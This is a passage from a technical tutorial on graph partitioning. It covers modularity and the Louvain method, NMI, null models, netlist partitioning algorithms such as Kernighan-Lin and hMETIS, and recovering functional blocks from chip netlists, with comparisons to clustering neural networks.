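where e(X,Y) is the number of edges between them, or their total strength if the edges have weights. Visit the nodes of the two triangles in alphabetical order. Moving *a* in with *b* raises Q by 0.102 and moving it in with *c* raises Q by 0.082, so *a* joins *b*. Node *c* then joins both of them for a gain of 0.163. Putting *d* in that triangle would lower Q by 0.071, so *d* pairs up with *e* instead. But *e* fits slightly better with *f* and moves there, and on the next sweep *d* follows. Both triangles are now complete. The algorithm collapses them into two nodes and tries a merger, which would change Q by 1/7 − 1/2 = −0.357, and so it stops.

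The order in which the algorithm visited the nodes caused *d*'s detour, and on larger graphs it can also affect the final partition. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the order made no significant difference to the final Q in their preliminary tests. However, two partitions with almost the same Q can assign many nodes to different communities. Maximizing Q also tends to merge communities below a certain size, a problem called the resolution limit.

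The method is fast enough to partition a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes. In the same paper, Blondel and colleagues also tested it on the call records of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company. The graph contained no information about language, yet in all but one of the 36 communities with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of members spoke the same language. This is a better reason to trust the method's output than its speed, and much stronger evidence than a high Q, because language played no part in finding the communities. The equivalent fact for a neural network would be what each cluster does.

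### Comparing two partitions

When a correct answer is available, as with a test chip, one wants to know how close a partition comes to it. Counting correctly placed nodes is awkward, because the groups have no fixed names and there may be more groups in one partition than in the other. A common alternative is normalized mutual information, or NMI, which Danon, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues, in *Comparing community structure identification*, proposed for testing community detection:

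NMI(A, B) = 2·I(A, B) / (H(A) + H(B))

H(A) is the entropy of a partition, roughly the average number of bits needed to say which group a node belongs to. I(A, B) is the mutual information, the number of those bits saved by knowing the node's group in the other partition. Identical partitions have an NMI of 1 and unrelated partitions have an NMI of 0. The split *ab* / *cdef* has an NMI of 0.48 with the true triangles, and the swapped split *abd* / *cef* has an NMI of 0.08.

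Values in between are difficult to interpret. *Robustness of community structure in networks* (2007) gives the same formula and notes that little can be said about what a value means, except that higher means more alike. The measure is also biased, as Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) show with an extreme case in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. If every node is in its own group, the partition contains no information about the true groups, but the mutual information is at its maximum, because a node's group identifies the node and hence its true group. Dividing by the entropies reduces the score, but not to zero. For the two triangles, six groups of one have an NMI of 0.56, higher than the 0.48 of a split with one node out of place.

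The inflation can be worse when there are many true groups. On a chip with 6,400 flip-flops in 200 registers of 32 bits each, an algorithm that left every flip-flop in its own group would get an NMI of about 0.75. Jerdee and colleagues propose a corrected measure that penalizes extra groups and divides by the entropy of the true partition alone. In their tests, the choice of measure changed which community detection algorithm looked best.

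Xu and Pagliarini grouped the flip-flops of nine test chips into registers with an average NMI of 0.95, against 0.86 for an earlier method, DANA, on the same chips. An average of 0.95 is unlikely to arise by chance, but similar lower scores can come from opposite mistakes, splitting registers or merging them. The researchers also report purity, which measures how far each recovered group consists of flip-flops from a single register. On a chip for the SHA-3 hash function, DANA had an NMI of 0.67 and a purity of 1.00, so it must have split registers into pieces without mixing them. On a chip for AES encryption, it had an NMI of 0.72 and a purity of 0.26, so it had merged many registers.

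A neural network has no designer's list to compare a clustering with, but researchers can compute the NMI between two clusterings of the same network, such as those from two runs of an algorithm or two ways of building the graph. A high value means that the clustering is stable, but the clusters may not correspond to anything the network does.

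## When a partition score is better than chance

A partitioning algorithm returns groups because it searches for them. Spectral clustering always returns k groups. The Louvain method can leave a graph whole, but it rarely does. Some exceptions, according to MathWorld, are complete graphs, in which every node has an edge to every other and no partition has a Q above zero, and very nearly complete random graphs, which score zero or close to it. The graphs people study are usually much sparser, and the algorithm finds some partition with a positive Q.

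Q can be high for reasons unrelated to modules. Suppose every weight in the image classifier from the previous section has the same value, so the network has learned nothing. If the inputs and the first hidden layer form one group and everything else forms the other, 84% of the edges fall inside groups, compared with 51% expected by chance. Q is 0.32, just inside Newman and Girvan's typical range for networks with communities. This score comes entirely from the layers, since neurons connect only to those in adjacent layers.

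### High scores in random graphs

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed that a graph with no structure can score even higher. It studied random graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of an edge. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2%, such a graph has about 400 edges. If you divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group has about 8 internal edges. But some other division typically gives each group about 36, so that 63% of all edges fall inside groups. Q is then about 0.49 by the paper's formula.

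This happens because there are so many possible divisions. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to divide 200 nodes into seven nearly equal groups. Almost all of them score as poorly as one would expect, but the algorithm searches for the best one.

The Q expected by chance depends on the graph's density, so no fixed threshold for Q can work for both sparse and dense graphs. Numerical experiments in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* show that it scales with the average of the square root of the degree, divided by the average degree. If the nodes have similar degrees, quadrupling the number of edges therefore halves it. A sparse netlist has a much higher chance level than a dense random graph, and pruning a neural network should raise its chance level too.

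### The resolution limit

Maximizing Q can also miss obvious groups. *Resolution limit in community detection* (Fortunato and Barthélemy, 2007) demonstrates this with a ring of cliques, which are sets of nodes that all have edges to each other. The ring has k cliques of five nodes each, and a single edge joins each clique to the next around the ring. The natural grouping puts each clique in its own group.

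Each clique has 10 internal edges, and there is one joining edge per clique, so the graph has m = 11k edges. The volume of a clique is 2 × 10 + 2 = 22. The merger formula from the previous section then gives the change in Q from putting two neighboring cliques in one group:

1/(11k) − 22²/(2 × (11k)²) = 1/(11k) − 2/k²

This is positive whenever k is greater than 22. With 30 cliques, the natural partition has a Q of 0.876 and the partition into 15 pairs has a Q of 0.888, so an algorithm that maximized Q perfectly would not return the natural partition.

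The cliques are the same whether there are 20 or 30 of them, but the number of edges expected between two cliques by chance is 22/k, which falls below 1 once k passes 22. After that, the single edge joining two neighbors is more than chance predicts, so merging them raises Q. More generally, two modules that have one edge to each other and one each to the rest of the graph will merge if both have fewer than √(m/2) internal edges. Modules with more outside connections can be merged even when they are much larger, with up to m/4 internal edges.

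Fortunato and Barthélemy maximized modularity (Q) for a benchmark electronic circuit with 512 components and 819 connections, and found 11 modules. When they ran the same procedure inside each module, they found 70 smaller ones, each with more internal edges than expected by chance. For the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the procedure divided 4 modules into 15. The finer partition had the lower Q in both cases but isn't necessarily the worse description, so a reverse engineer can't tell from Q alone whether 11 or 70 modules is closer to what the circuit's designer intended.

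The resolution limit depends on how the connections between modules are spread, according to *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009). If each clique's external strength of 2 is spread evenly over all the other cliques instead of over two neighbors, merging two cliques lowers Q for any number of cliques above two. An unpruned perceptron, with its many weak edges, is closer to this case than a netlist is, so the limit may be less of a problem there. Changing the score does not fully solve the problem. *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014) notes that any score for a flat partition of a whole graph either has a resolution limit or needs an external parameter to set the resolution.

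### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when the natural partition has the highest Q, many others score nearly as high. Good and colleagues calculate that merging two of k equal groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 groups. An algorithm can also combine these mergers. If 20 groups form a chain, it can cut or keep each of the 19 links between them, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 partitions. If every group has some connection to every other, there are about 52 trillion. The best partition therefore becomes harder to pick out as the number of modules grows.

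High-scoring partitions can differ in their largest groups, which matters more than differing only in their smallest. Good and colleagues sampled about 1,200 partitions of the 482-node metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. Almost half of the disagreement among the high-scoring partitions came from the two largest groups. The Louvain method missed some of this variety. The average density of the modules it found varied only about half as much as with a slower, more random search, so repeated Louvain runs can agree with each other more than the full set of good partitions does.

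An exact method would at least settle which partition has the highest Q. *The Bayan Algorithm* (Aref, Chheda and Mostajabdaveh, 2022) describes one for graphs with up to about 3,000 edges, but the image classifier has 400,000 before pruning. Graphs of that size require approximate methods, which rarely find the partition with the highest Q, according to *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition* (2023). Good and colleagues suggest combining many high-scoring partitions to find the pieces they share. They expect other scores to have the same problem, so switching to n-cut is unlikely to solve it.

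### Describing a graph or explaining it

Peixoto (2021) goes further and concludes that researchers should generally stop using methods like modularity maximization to learn how a network came to be. Peixoto calls these methods descriptive because they find groups that fit some definition of a good group. Inferential methods instead estimate what random process could have produced the graph. You need an inferential method if your conclusion would change on learning that the graph was completely random. For chip layout it wouldn't, because the engineer wants short wires either way, but someone who claims that a neural network learned modules would have to withdraw the claim.

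The usual inferential tool is the stochastic block model. It assumes that every node belongs to a hidden group and that the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The researcher looks for the grouping that best fits the graph, with a penalty for each extra group. In a random graph, extra groups don't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty, so the best grouping is a single group. Modularity maximization finds 15 groups in one of Peixoto's random graph examples.

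Peixoto argues that a partition found by maximizing Q isn't necessarily significant, even if its Q is significantly higher than in randomized graphs. For example, adding one small clique to a random graph may raise Q enough to pass this test, but the algorithm will also divide the rest of the graph into groups, and those groups are noise.

Earlier papers had defended descriptive methods. *Different approaches to community detection* (Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues, 2017) argues that "community" has no single correct definition and that the method should depend on the purpose. Laying out a circuit requires a small cut between groups of similar size. Studying flow through a network requires groups in which the flow stays for a long time, which may be different groups. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) calls the variety of definitions a strength,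 because different processes produce different kinds of network.

The two camps are also mathematically related. Rosvall and colleagues point out that maximizing Q can be interpreted as fitting one particular block model, and Newman (2013), in *Community detection and graph partitioning*, converts two widely used inference methods into minimum-cut problems. Inference also does not always prevent overfitting. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared how well different methods describe a network's edges with how well they predict missing ones. Modularity maximization described edges well but predicted missing ones only moderately well, which suggests that it fits noise, but one of the Bayesian block models had the same problem.

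Another drawback of block models for neural networks is that they group nodes that connect to the rest of the graph in the same way, even if those nodes have no edges to each other. Neurons in one layer fit this description well, so a standard block model might just group the neurons by layer.

Peixoto's question still seems right for neural networks, because a claim about learned modules is a claim about what training produced. *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026) cautiously runs both modularity maximization and inferential methods on the same data. Researchers who use only a descriptive score need a good null model.

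### Choosing a null model

A null model keeps some properties of a graph and randomizes the rest. If the real graph scores better than the randomized graphs, the kept properties are not enough to explain its score. The table lists the main null models for netlists and neural networks.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | The architecture and the method of drawing the starting weights | Is the network more clusterable than before training? |
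| Shuffling all weights within a layer | The exact set of weights in each layer | Does it matter which neurons the strong weights connect? |
| Shuffling only the non-zero weights | The set of weights and the pattern of missing edges | Do the edge strengths add grouping to the pattern that pruning left? |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | The number of edges at each node | Is there more grouping than the degrees alone would produce? |
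| Random groups of matched size | The whole graph and the sizes of the groups | Does a group differ from an arbitrary set of nodes of the same size? |

Training changes both the sizes of the weights and their arrangement, so a difference from a fresh initialization could come from either. Shuffling the weights within a layer isolates the effect of arrangement. In a pruned network, however, shuffling all the weights also moves the zeros, and a neuron that had lost every connection may get some back. Shuffling only the non-zero weights avoids this and is a stricter test of the connection strengths, but it can't detect modules defined only by which connections survived pruning.

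Neither shuffle preserves degrees. A neuron with many large weights usually loses most of them to other neurons, so the real network can differ from its shuffled copies just because some neurons are much better connected than others. Degree-preserving rewiring avoids this by repeatedly picking two edges, say *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, and replacing them with *a*–*d* and *c*–*b*. In a neural network, both edges should come from the same pair of layers. Otherwise the rewiring destroys the layers, and even the classifier with identical weights would score better than the null model.

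The fair comparison for a partition's Q is the Q that the same search finds on a rewired copy of the graph. Q already subtracts the share of edges expected from the degrees, but that expectation is for a partition chosen in advance, and the algorithm chooses its partition after seeing the graph.

Random groups are a poor test of a partition's score because the algorithm chose its groups to maximize that score. In the random graph of Guimerà and colleagues, the groups that maximize Q have 36 internal edges and random groups have 8, so even a partition of a random graph would pass easily. Random groups are useful for testing a property that the algorithm didn't optimize, such as how much a network's accuracy falls when someone switches the group off. They should contain the same number of neurons from each layer as the real group, because damage to one layer may reduce accuracy more than damage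 to another.

Kojaku and Masuda (2017), in *A generalised significance test for individual communities in networks*, test a single group by comparing its score with those of the communities that the algorithm finds in randomized networks, taking the group's size into account. *Computing the statistical significance of optimized communities in networks* (2018) found that one such test, the QS-Test, produced false positives on random networks more often than its 5% cutoff should allow. *A generalized hypothesis test for community structure in networks* (2021) points out that common tests reject only one specific null model, which does not establish that a network has communities.

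### Significance and size of effect

Researchers often express the comparison as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real score and the average score of the randomized graphs. *Fast and accurate determination of modularity and its effect size* (2014) calls this an effect size, but the z-score also depends on how much the randomized graphs' scores vary, which may be very little for a large graph.

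Suppose a network has an n-cut of 10.0 with twelve clusters, and its shuffled copies average 10.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The real network is ten standard deviations better, which can't plausibly be luck. Yet on average 83% of the edge ends in a cluster lead out of it, compared with 85% in the shuffled copies, so nobody would call these clusters modules. A p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap either. If the real network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies, p is about 0.02 whether the gap is large or small.

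Raw scores are also a poor way to compare networks of different sizes. Good and colleagues show that the highest possible Q tends toward 1 as a graph gains modules, even if the modules are no better separated. The huge web graph used to test the Louvain method had a Q of at least 0.984, and Good and colleagues suggest that this may only mean the graph is very different from a random one. A study therefore needs to report the score, the score of the null model, and the spread.

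### When edge strengths hide communities

Some graphs have real communities that are too faint to detect. In *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025) calculated how edge strengths affect whether a spectral method that maximizes Q can detect communities. Their model has two communities of equal size and an average of K edges per node. If all edges have the same strength, the method does better than guessing only when nodes average over √K more edges inside their own community than to the other one. For K = 128 the threshold is 11.3, so an average of 70 edges inside and 58 outside is just enough.

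Random edge strengths that have nothing to do with the communities raise the threshold. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the threshold rises to √(2K), or 16. The same 70 and 58 edges are no longer enough, and a researcher would do better to ignore the strengths. In general, the threshold rises with the average squared strength divided by the square of the average strength. For the absolute values of weights drawn from a bell curve around zero, the formula gives a threshold about 25% higher than for equal strengths.

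Partitioning an unpruned perceptron requires the edge strengths, because without them only the layers could be found. Radicchi and colleagues also consider communities that appear only in the strengths. With K = 128 and exponential strengths, the spectral method can detect these communities only if edges inside a community are at least about 28% stronger on average than edges between communities. If all inside edges share one strength and all outside edges share another, the threshold is 19%, although sorting the edges by strength would then reveal the communities. Other methods might do better than the spectral method.

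The model has no layers and assumes that an edge's strength is unrelated to the degrees of its nodes, so the exact thresholds won't apply to trained networks. The ranking of the distributions also held in simulations with more than two communities. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that taking logarithms of the strengths, or replacing them with ranks, might make communities easier to detect by reducing the influence of the largest values. They have not yet tested this systematically, but it would be an easy check for any study that finds no clusters in a weight graph.

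## Splitting a netlist for chip layout

Netlist partitioning began as a packing problem. *An Efficient Heuristic Procedure for Partitioning Graphs* (1970), by Kernighan and Lin, gives the example of placing electronic components on printed circuit cards. Each card holds a limited number of components, and a connection between cards costs much more than one within a card, so the designer wants to minimize the connections between them.

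*Recent Directions in Netlist Partitioning* (Alpert and Kahng, 1995) lists uses that range from laying out a single chip to spreading a prototype over hundreds of reprogrammable chips. To lay out a chip, a program can divide the netlist in two, assign each part to one half of the area, and repeat this within each half. A good split cuts few wires, because wires between the halves tend to be longer than wires within them, and longer wires make the chip larger and slower.

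The parts must also be similar in size, for example each between 45% and 55% of the total. This balance constraint rules out the trivial split that puts every gate on one side.

### Nets that join many gates

A net is a wire together with the gate that drives it and the gates that receive its signal. Layout programs usually represent a net as a hyperedge, which can join any number of nodes, rather than as several ordinary edges. A graph made of hyperedges is a hypergraph. Splitting a net counts as one cut however many gates it has on each side, because a single wire across the boundary can carry the signal to every gate on the other side.

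Some methods, including spectral clustering, need ordinary edges. The standard conversion, the clique model, draws an edge of strength 1/(n − 1) between every two gates on a net of n gates. On a net of three gates, any split cuts two edges of strength 1/2, which gives the correct total strength of 1. On a net of four gates, separating one gate still gives a total of 1, but splitting the gates two and two cuts four edges of strength 1/3, for a total of 1.33.

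*Multilevel Hypergraph Partitioning* (Karypis, Aggarwal and colleagues, 1999) points out that no other choice of strengths would fix this. With four gates, separating any single gate costs 1 only if that gate's three edges add up to 1. Separating a pair then costs 2 minus twice the strength of the edge between the two gates in the pair. For this to equal 1 for every pair, every edge would need a strength of 1/2, but then each gate's edges would add up to 1.5.

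The error is largest for clock and reset nets, which can reach every flip-flop on a chip. (A reset signal returns flip-flops to a known starting state.) Alpert and Kahng calculate that a clock net with 1,000 connections becomes 499,500 edges. Splitting its gates evenly adds about 250 to the cut in the clique model, compared with 1 in the hypergraph. A program can therefore reduce the cut by about 250 by putting all the flip-flops in one half of the chip, regardless of their function. The extra edges also slow the computation, and some methods discard large nets.

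### Kernighan-Lin: swapping pairs

The Kernighan-Lin algorithm starts from any split into two equal halves and improves it by swapping gates. The circuit below has eight gates and nine wires, each joining two gates.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4
|     |     |     |
8 --- 7     6 --- 5
```

The best equal split separates the left square from the right one and cuts only the wire from 2 to 3. If the algorithm starts with the top row in one half and the bottom row in the other, its first split cuts the four vertical wires.

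For each gate x, the algorithm computes D(x), the number of its wires that cross the boundary minus the number that don't. Gate 1 has one wire of each type, so D(1) = 0. Gate 2 has one that crosses and two that don't, so D(2) = −1. Lienig (2022), in *Netlist and System Partitioning*, gives the gain from swapping gates x and y, meaning the reduction in cut wires, as

gain = D(x) + D(y) − 2c(x, y)

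where c(x, y) is 1 if a wire joins the two gates and 0 otherwise. The last term is needed because a wire between the two gates is still cut after they trade places. Swapping 1 and 8, for example, has a gain of 0 + 0 − 2 = −2.

No swap has a positive gain at the start, so a method that accepted only improvements would stop with four cut wires. Kernighan-Lin makes the best available swap anyway, locks the two gates so they can't move again, recomputes D for the unlocked gates, and repeats this until every gate is locked. The table shows the full pass, with ties going to the lowest-numbered gates.

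| Swap | D values | Gain | Wires cut afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 4 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 and 7 | −1 and −2 | −3 | 4 |
| 4 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first swap gains nothing, but it leaves gate 6 with both its wires crossing the boundary and gate 2 with two of its three, so the second swap gains 3. After the fourth swap, the two halves have exchanged all their gates, which gives the original split again. The algorithm then keeps the first two swaps and undoes the rest. It starts another pass from there, finds no improvement, and stops.

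This result depended on a lucky choice among six swaps that tied for best at the start. If the algorithm had chosen another of the six, 1 with 7, no split in the rest of the pass would have cut fewer than four wires, and it would have kept the starting split. Users therefore often run the algorithm from several starting points.

A simple implementation compares every possible pair before each swap, so the time for a pass grows with the cube of the number of gates. Alpert and Kahng note that keeping the gains in a sorted list reduces this to about the square, which is still slow for a large chip.

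### Fiduccia-Mattheyses: moving one gate at a time

Fiduccia and Mattheyses made each pass much faster in *A Linear-Time Heuristic for Improving Network Partitions* (1982). Their algorithm still locks gates and looks back over the pass, but it moves single gates instead of swapping pairs. The halves can't stay exactly equal, so each may differ from its target size by up to the size of the largest gate.

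The algorithm also works directly on hyperedges. Moving a gate to the other side uncuts every cut net that has no other gate on the original side, and cuts every net whose gates were all on that side. The gate's gain is the number of nets uncut minus the number newly cut. In the eight-gate circuit, where every net has two gates, this equals D. With ties broken as before, the algorithm moves gates 1, 5, 6 and 2 in turn, and the number of cut wires after each move is 4, 4, 2 and 1.

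Two observations make a pass fast. The first is that a gain is a whole number no larger than the number of nets on the gate, so the program can keep a list, or bucket, of gates for each possible gain. It can then find the best gate by taking one from the highest bucket that isn't empty, without searching through all the gates. When a gate's gain changes, the program moves it to another bucket.

The other observation is that most moves change few gains. If a net has 300 gates on each side, no single move can repair it, even after one of them has moved, so none of its gates needs a new gain. A net affects gains only when one side has none or only one of its gates. Once a net has a locked gate on each side, it stays cut for the rest of the pass. Fiduccia and Mattheyses prove that the program needs to update the gains on any net at most three times per pass, so the time for a pass is proportional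 to the total number of connections between gates and nets. On four chips of 214 to 306 cells, their program finished in two to five passes and took about one to two seconds on a 1980s VAX computer.

Ties for the highest gain remain a problem. In a benchmark circuit with 833 nodes, 15 to 30 nodes typically share the highest gain at any moment, according to Alpert and Kahng. Moving the node that entered the bucket most recently gives considerably better results than choosing at random or moving the oldest. This may be because a move changes the gains of neighboring gates, which then go to the front of their buckets, so gates that belong together tend to move one after another.

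### The multilevel scheme of hMETIS

Moving gates singly often gives poor results on large circuits, because a tightly connected group has to cross the boundary one gate at a time, and the first few moves make the cut worse. Karypis and colleagues deal with this in their program hMETIS by working at several levels of detail:

1. **Coarsen.** Merge gates that share nets into single nodes, then merge those nodes, and continue until the hypergraph is small, usually with fewer than 200 nodes.
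2. **Split.** Divide the small hypergraph in two. The program makes ten attempts and discards those whose cut is more than 10% worse than the best.
3. **Refine.** Undo the merging one level at a time. At each level, improve the split with Fiduccia-Mattheyses moves.

In the eight-gate circuit, coarsening might merge gate 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and 7 with 8. If we start from the same top and bottom halves, swapping node {1, 2} with node {5, 6} gives the best split in one step, with a gain of 3, so the swap that gained nothing is no longer needed.

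Coarsening also shrinks large nets, since merged gates count as one. This helps because moving one gate at a time rarely brings a net onto one side when it has many gates on both. Refinement can be brief because each level starts from a good split. hMETIS makes at most two passes per level, and its faster version ends a pass when the number of consecutive moves without improvement reaches 1% of the number of nodes.

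Karypis and colleagues tested hMETIS on 23 benchmark circuits, with each part limited to 45% to 55% of the circuit. Its splits were on average 6% to 23% better than those of earlier programs, and it often took a quarter to a tenth of the time. It could split a hypergraph with more than 100,000 nodes in a few minutes. They also report that METIS, an earlier program for ordinary graphs, found substantially better splits than spectral methods and was often a hundred times faster. Those comparisons concern balanced splits with few cut edges, so they don't establish which method is better at finding modules.

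### What current partitioners do

The multilevel scheme is still standard. *A Multi-Level Framework for Multi-Objective Hypergraph Partitioning* (2025) tests a new variant against hMETIS and three other programs on two common sets of benchmark circuits. Much recent work keeps the scheme's three stages but changes what the program minimizes.

*RePart* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a circuit among several FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that engineers use to test a design before manufacture. Each FPGA has direct links to only some of the others, so a signal may have to pass through several on the way. RePart therefore minimizes the total number of links that signals cross, instead of the number of cut nets, while staying within each chip's limits. It can also copy a gate onto a second FPGA when that reduces communication, in which case the groups overlap and are not strictly a partition.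 On the Titan23 circuits, RePart's total was 52.3% lower than that of KaHyPar, a leading general-purpose partitioner. Part of this advantage comes from the objective, since KaHyPar minimizes the cut without accounting for how the chips are linked.

*SAAP* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) divides a circuit whose gates already have positions on the chip, so that several processors can route the wires in parallel. Each part must occupy a continuous region of the chip, and the regions may not overlap. The boundaries therefore depend on the gates' positions as well as their connections.

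### Why a good layout split can ignore the modules

Layout programs don't need to follow the designer's modules. Alpert and Kahng observe that the blocks of a functional description do "not necessarily map well" onto a division of the physical layout. For example, a few lines of code can specify a bank of registers that takes up a large part of the chip. They conclude that layout has to work with large, flattened netlists, which lack the module boundaries that a reverse engineer tries to recover.

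The balance constraint alone can force a split through a module. If a multiplier has 7,000 of a chip's 10,000 gates and neither part may exceed 5,500, at least 1,500 of the multiplier's gates must go in the other part. Alpert and Kahng give an example with six nodes and edges of different strengths. The best split into equal halves cuts edges with a total strength of 300. The split they call "arguably more natural", into two nodes and four, cuts only 19. Without the balance constraint, the smallest cut has a strength of 18 and separates one node from the other five. Dividing the cut by the product of the two parts' sizes favors the natural split, much as dividing by volume does in n-cut.

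Minimizing the number of cut wires can also put a boundary in the wrong place. A decoder circuit takes an N-bit number and switches on one of 2ᴺ output wires. With N = 6, separating the decoder from the circuits that supply its input cuts 6 wires, while separating it from the circuits it controls cuts 64. A program that minimizes the cut will tend to keep the decoder with the circuits it controls, even if the designer put it in the module that supplies its input.

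When engineers need to keep modules whole, they identify them before partitioning rather than relying on the cut to find them. *ChipletPart* (Graening, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) divides large systems into chiplets, small chips that share a package. It treats each ready-made block as a single node from the start, because splitting a block between chiplets would make it harder to test and reuse. This requires knowing which parts of the circuit belong to each block, and a flattened netlist lacks that information.

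In *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018) use "netlist partitioning" to mean recovering words (groups of signals that together carry one number), modules or larger blocks, and warn readers not to confuse it with the optimization problem in the layout literature. The two problems also need different tests. A layout engineer can compare two balanced splits by counting cut nets, without knowing what any gate does. Meade and colleagues instead use normalized mutual information to compare the words they recover with those in the original design. They caution that one signal may belong to two words, just as a merged gate may belong to two modules.

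## Recovering functional blocks from flattened chips

A layout program can cut a netlist wherever few wires cross, but a reverse engineer needs cuts that separate the designer's functional blocks. Many attempts to find these blocks assume that wiring is denser inside a block than across its boundary.

Arithmetic blocks fit the assumption that a functional block has many wires inside it and few to the rest of the chip. A simple 32-bit multiplier has about 6,000 gates, but only 128 wires carry its two inputs and its result. Some other blocks fit it badly, such as one that selects one of four 32-bit numbers, which can consist of 96 small switches with 64 wires between them and 162 to the outside. A method designed to cut few wires tends to divide this block among its neighbors.

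It is unclear how often real designs resemble the multiplier. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering*, note that these methods need a good correlation between density and function, which is "yet to be proven".

Even with a correct partition, the analyst still has to work out what each part does. *CRESS* (2026), a paper on attacks that use hardware reverse engineering, describes a later step in which the analyst compares the recovered modules with a library of known ones.

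### Matching a netlist to a block diagram

Burcin Cakir and Sharad Malik studied a case where the analyst knows what the chip should contain. A company that sends its design to an outside factory may worry that someone will add malicious circuitry. The company can recover the finished chip's netlist, but must then work out which gates belong to which part of the design.

*Reverse Engineering Digital ICs through Geometric Embedding of Circuit Graphs* (Cakir and Malik, 2018) compares the recovered netlist with a reference design with labeled blocks. Their follow-up, *Revealing cluster hierarchy in gate-level ICs using block diagrams* (2019), needs only a block diagram that gives the relative size of each block.

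Both methods begin with a geometric embedding, which positions each part of the circuit in space based on its connections. According to Karadağ and colleagues, both cluster gates using an eigenvalue decomposition of the adjacency matrix A, which contains the edge strengths. This is closely related to the spectral clustering described earlier, which used the Laplacian. In an eigenvector of A, the sum of the values at a node's neighbors, weighted by edge strength, equals the node's own value times the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore tend to give connected nodes similar values.

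A graph of two triangles, *abc* and *def*, joined by an edge between *c* and *d*, shows how this works. The largest eigenvalue is 2.41, and its eigenvector is 1 at *a*, *b*, *e* and *f* and 1.41 at *c* and *d*. These values are higher at the better-connected nodes, but they don't separate the triangles. The next eigenvalue is 1.73, and its eigenvector is 1 at *a* and *b*, 0.73 at *c*, −0.73 at *d*, and −1 at *e* and *f*. At each node, the neighbors' values add up to 1.73 times the node's own value. For example, *a* has the value 1, and its neighbors *b* and *c* add up to 1.73. The second eigenvector separates the triangles because its values are positive on *abc* and negative on *def*.

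The 2019 method has three steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every node in the netlist.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on the coordinates to divide the circuit into parts.
3. Map each part to a block in the diagram.

The diagram helps because it shows how many blocks to look for and roughly how large they should be. If it shows blocks with 60%, 30% and 10% of the gates, an analyst can easily match them to clusters with 58%, 31% and 11%. Size alone can't distinguish equally large blocks, such as two copies of a processor core.

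The 2018 method takes the blocks from the reference design instead of guessing them. It computes an embedding for every wire in both circuits, then uses bipartite matching to pair wires in one circuit with wires in the other so that the pairs fit as well as possible overall. The pairs show which block of the reference design each part of the recovered netlist belongs to.

Cakir and Malik tested both methods on designs of various sizes, including OpenSPARC T1, an open-source multicore processor. Each method matched over 90% of gates to the correct block.

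That is a good result for the intended use, since an inspector can examine one block at a time instead of the whole chip. However, the share of gates matched depends mostly on the large blocks. If one block held 80% of a chip's gates, assigning every gate to it would score 80%. On a chip with 100,000 gates, a 90% score means 10,000 gates are misplaced, which could include several entire small blocks.

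The tests also provide little evidence about whether a chip's modules can be identified from its wiring alone, because both methods received a list of the blocks. A researcher who partitions a neural network has no reference design or block diagram, and doesn't know how many modules to expect, if any.

### Clustering without a diagram

Couch, Reilly and colleagues (2016) used only the wiring. Azriel and colleagues describe Couch's method as purely graph-based. It searches approximately for the partition with the lowest n-cut and, by their account, uses no information about what the gates do. Couch's group also compared the resulting pieces to find similar ones.

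The circuits Couch's group tested included different designs and the same design synthesized in different ways. The method grouped some pieces of different designs in the same cluster. Meade and colleagues point out that the designs may have contained similar components or the method may have made mistakes, and that Couch's group did not examine these pieces thoroughly. They add that the method could easily mislabel a structure it had not seen before, especially after learning from a small set of circuits.

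Werner and colleagues (2018) used the Louvain method, which maximizes modularity, but set the strength of each edge from three properties: the type of signal (such as clock, reset or enable), the signal's distance, and the edge's betweenness. Signal type matters because a reset wire can reach every part of a chip, so sharing one is weak evidence that two gates belong together. Betweenness reflects how many of the shortest paths between nodes pass through an edge, and a high value is a sign that the edge joins two clusters. In the two-triangle graph, the edge between *c* and *d*, which joins the two triangles, lies on nine shortest paths, while the edge between *a* and *c* lies on four and the edge between *a* and *b* on one.

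Werner's method also has a parameter, γ, that controls the number and size of the clusters. Such a parameter usually multiplies the share of edges expected by chance in the formula for Q. In the two-triangle example, any γ from 0.29 to 2.33 then puts each triangle in its own group. A smaller γ puts all six nodes in one group, and a larger one breaks up the triangles.

According to Azriel and colleagues, Werner's group adjusted γ for each case study and inspected the netlist graph by eye. This is a sensible way to study an unfamiliar chip, but it makes the method hard to evaluate, because adjusting γ until the clusters look right uses some knowledge of the answer.

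Weber and colleagues (2022) also applied graph clustering algorithms to gate-level netlists. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2023) added the gates' physical positions. Their program, GraphClusNet, feeds this information into a graph neural network (a neural network that takes a graph as input), which divides the netlist into clusters.

### Registers have few internal wires

Density works worst for registers. For example, suppose a circuit has three 4-bit registers, A, B and C, and at every clock tick it copies A into B and B into C, bit by bit. If each flip-flop is a node, the graph has 12 nodes and 8 edges, which form four separate chains, each with one bit from each register.

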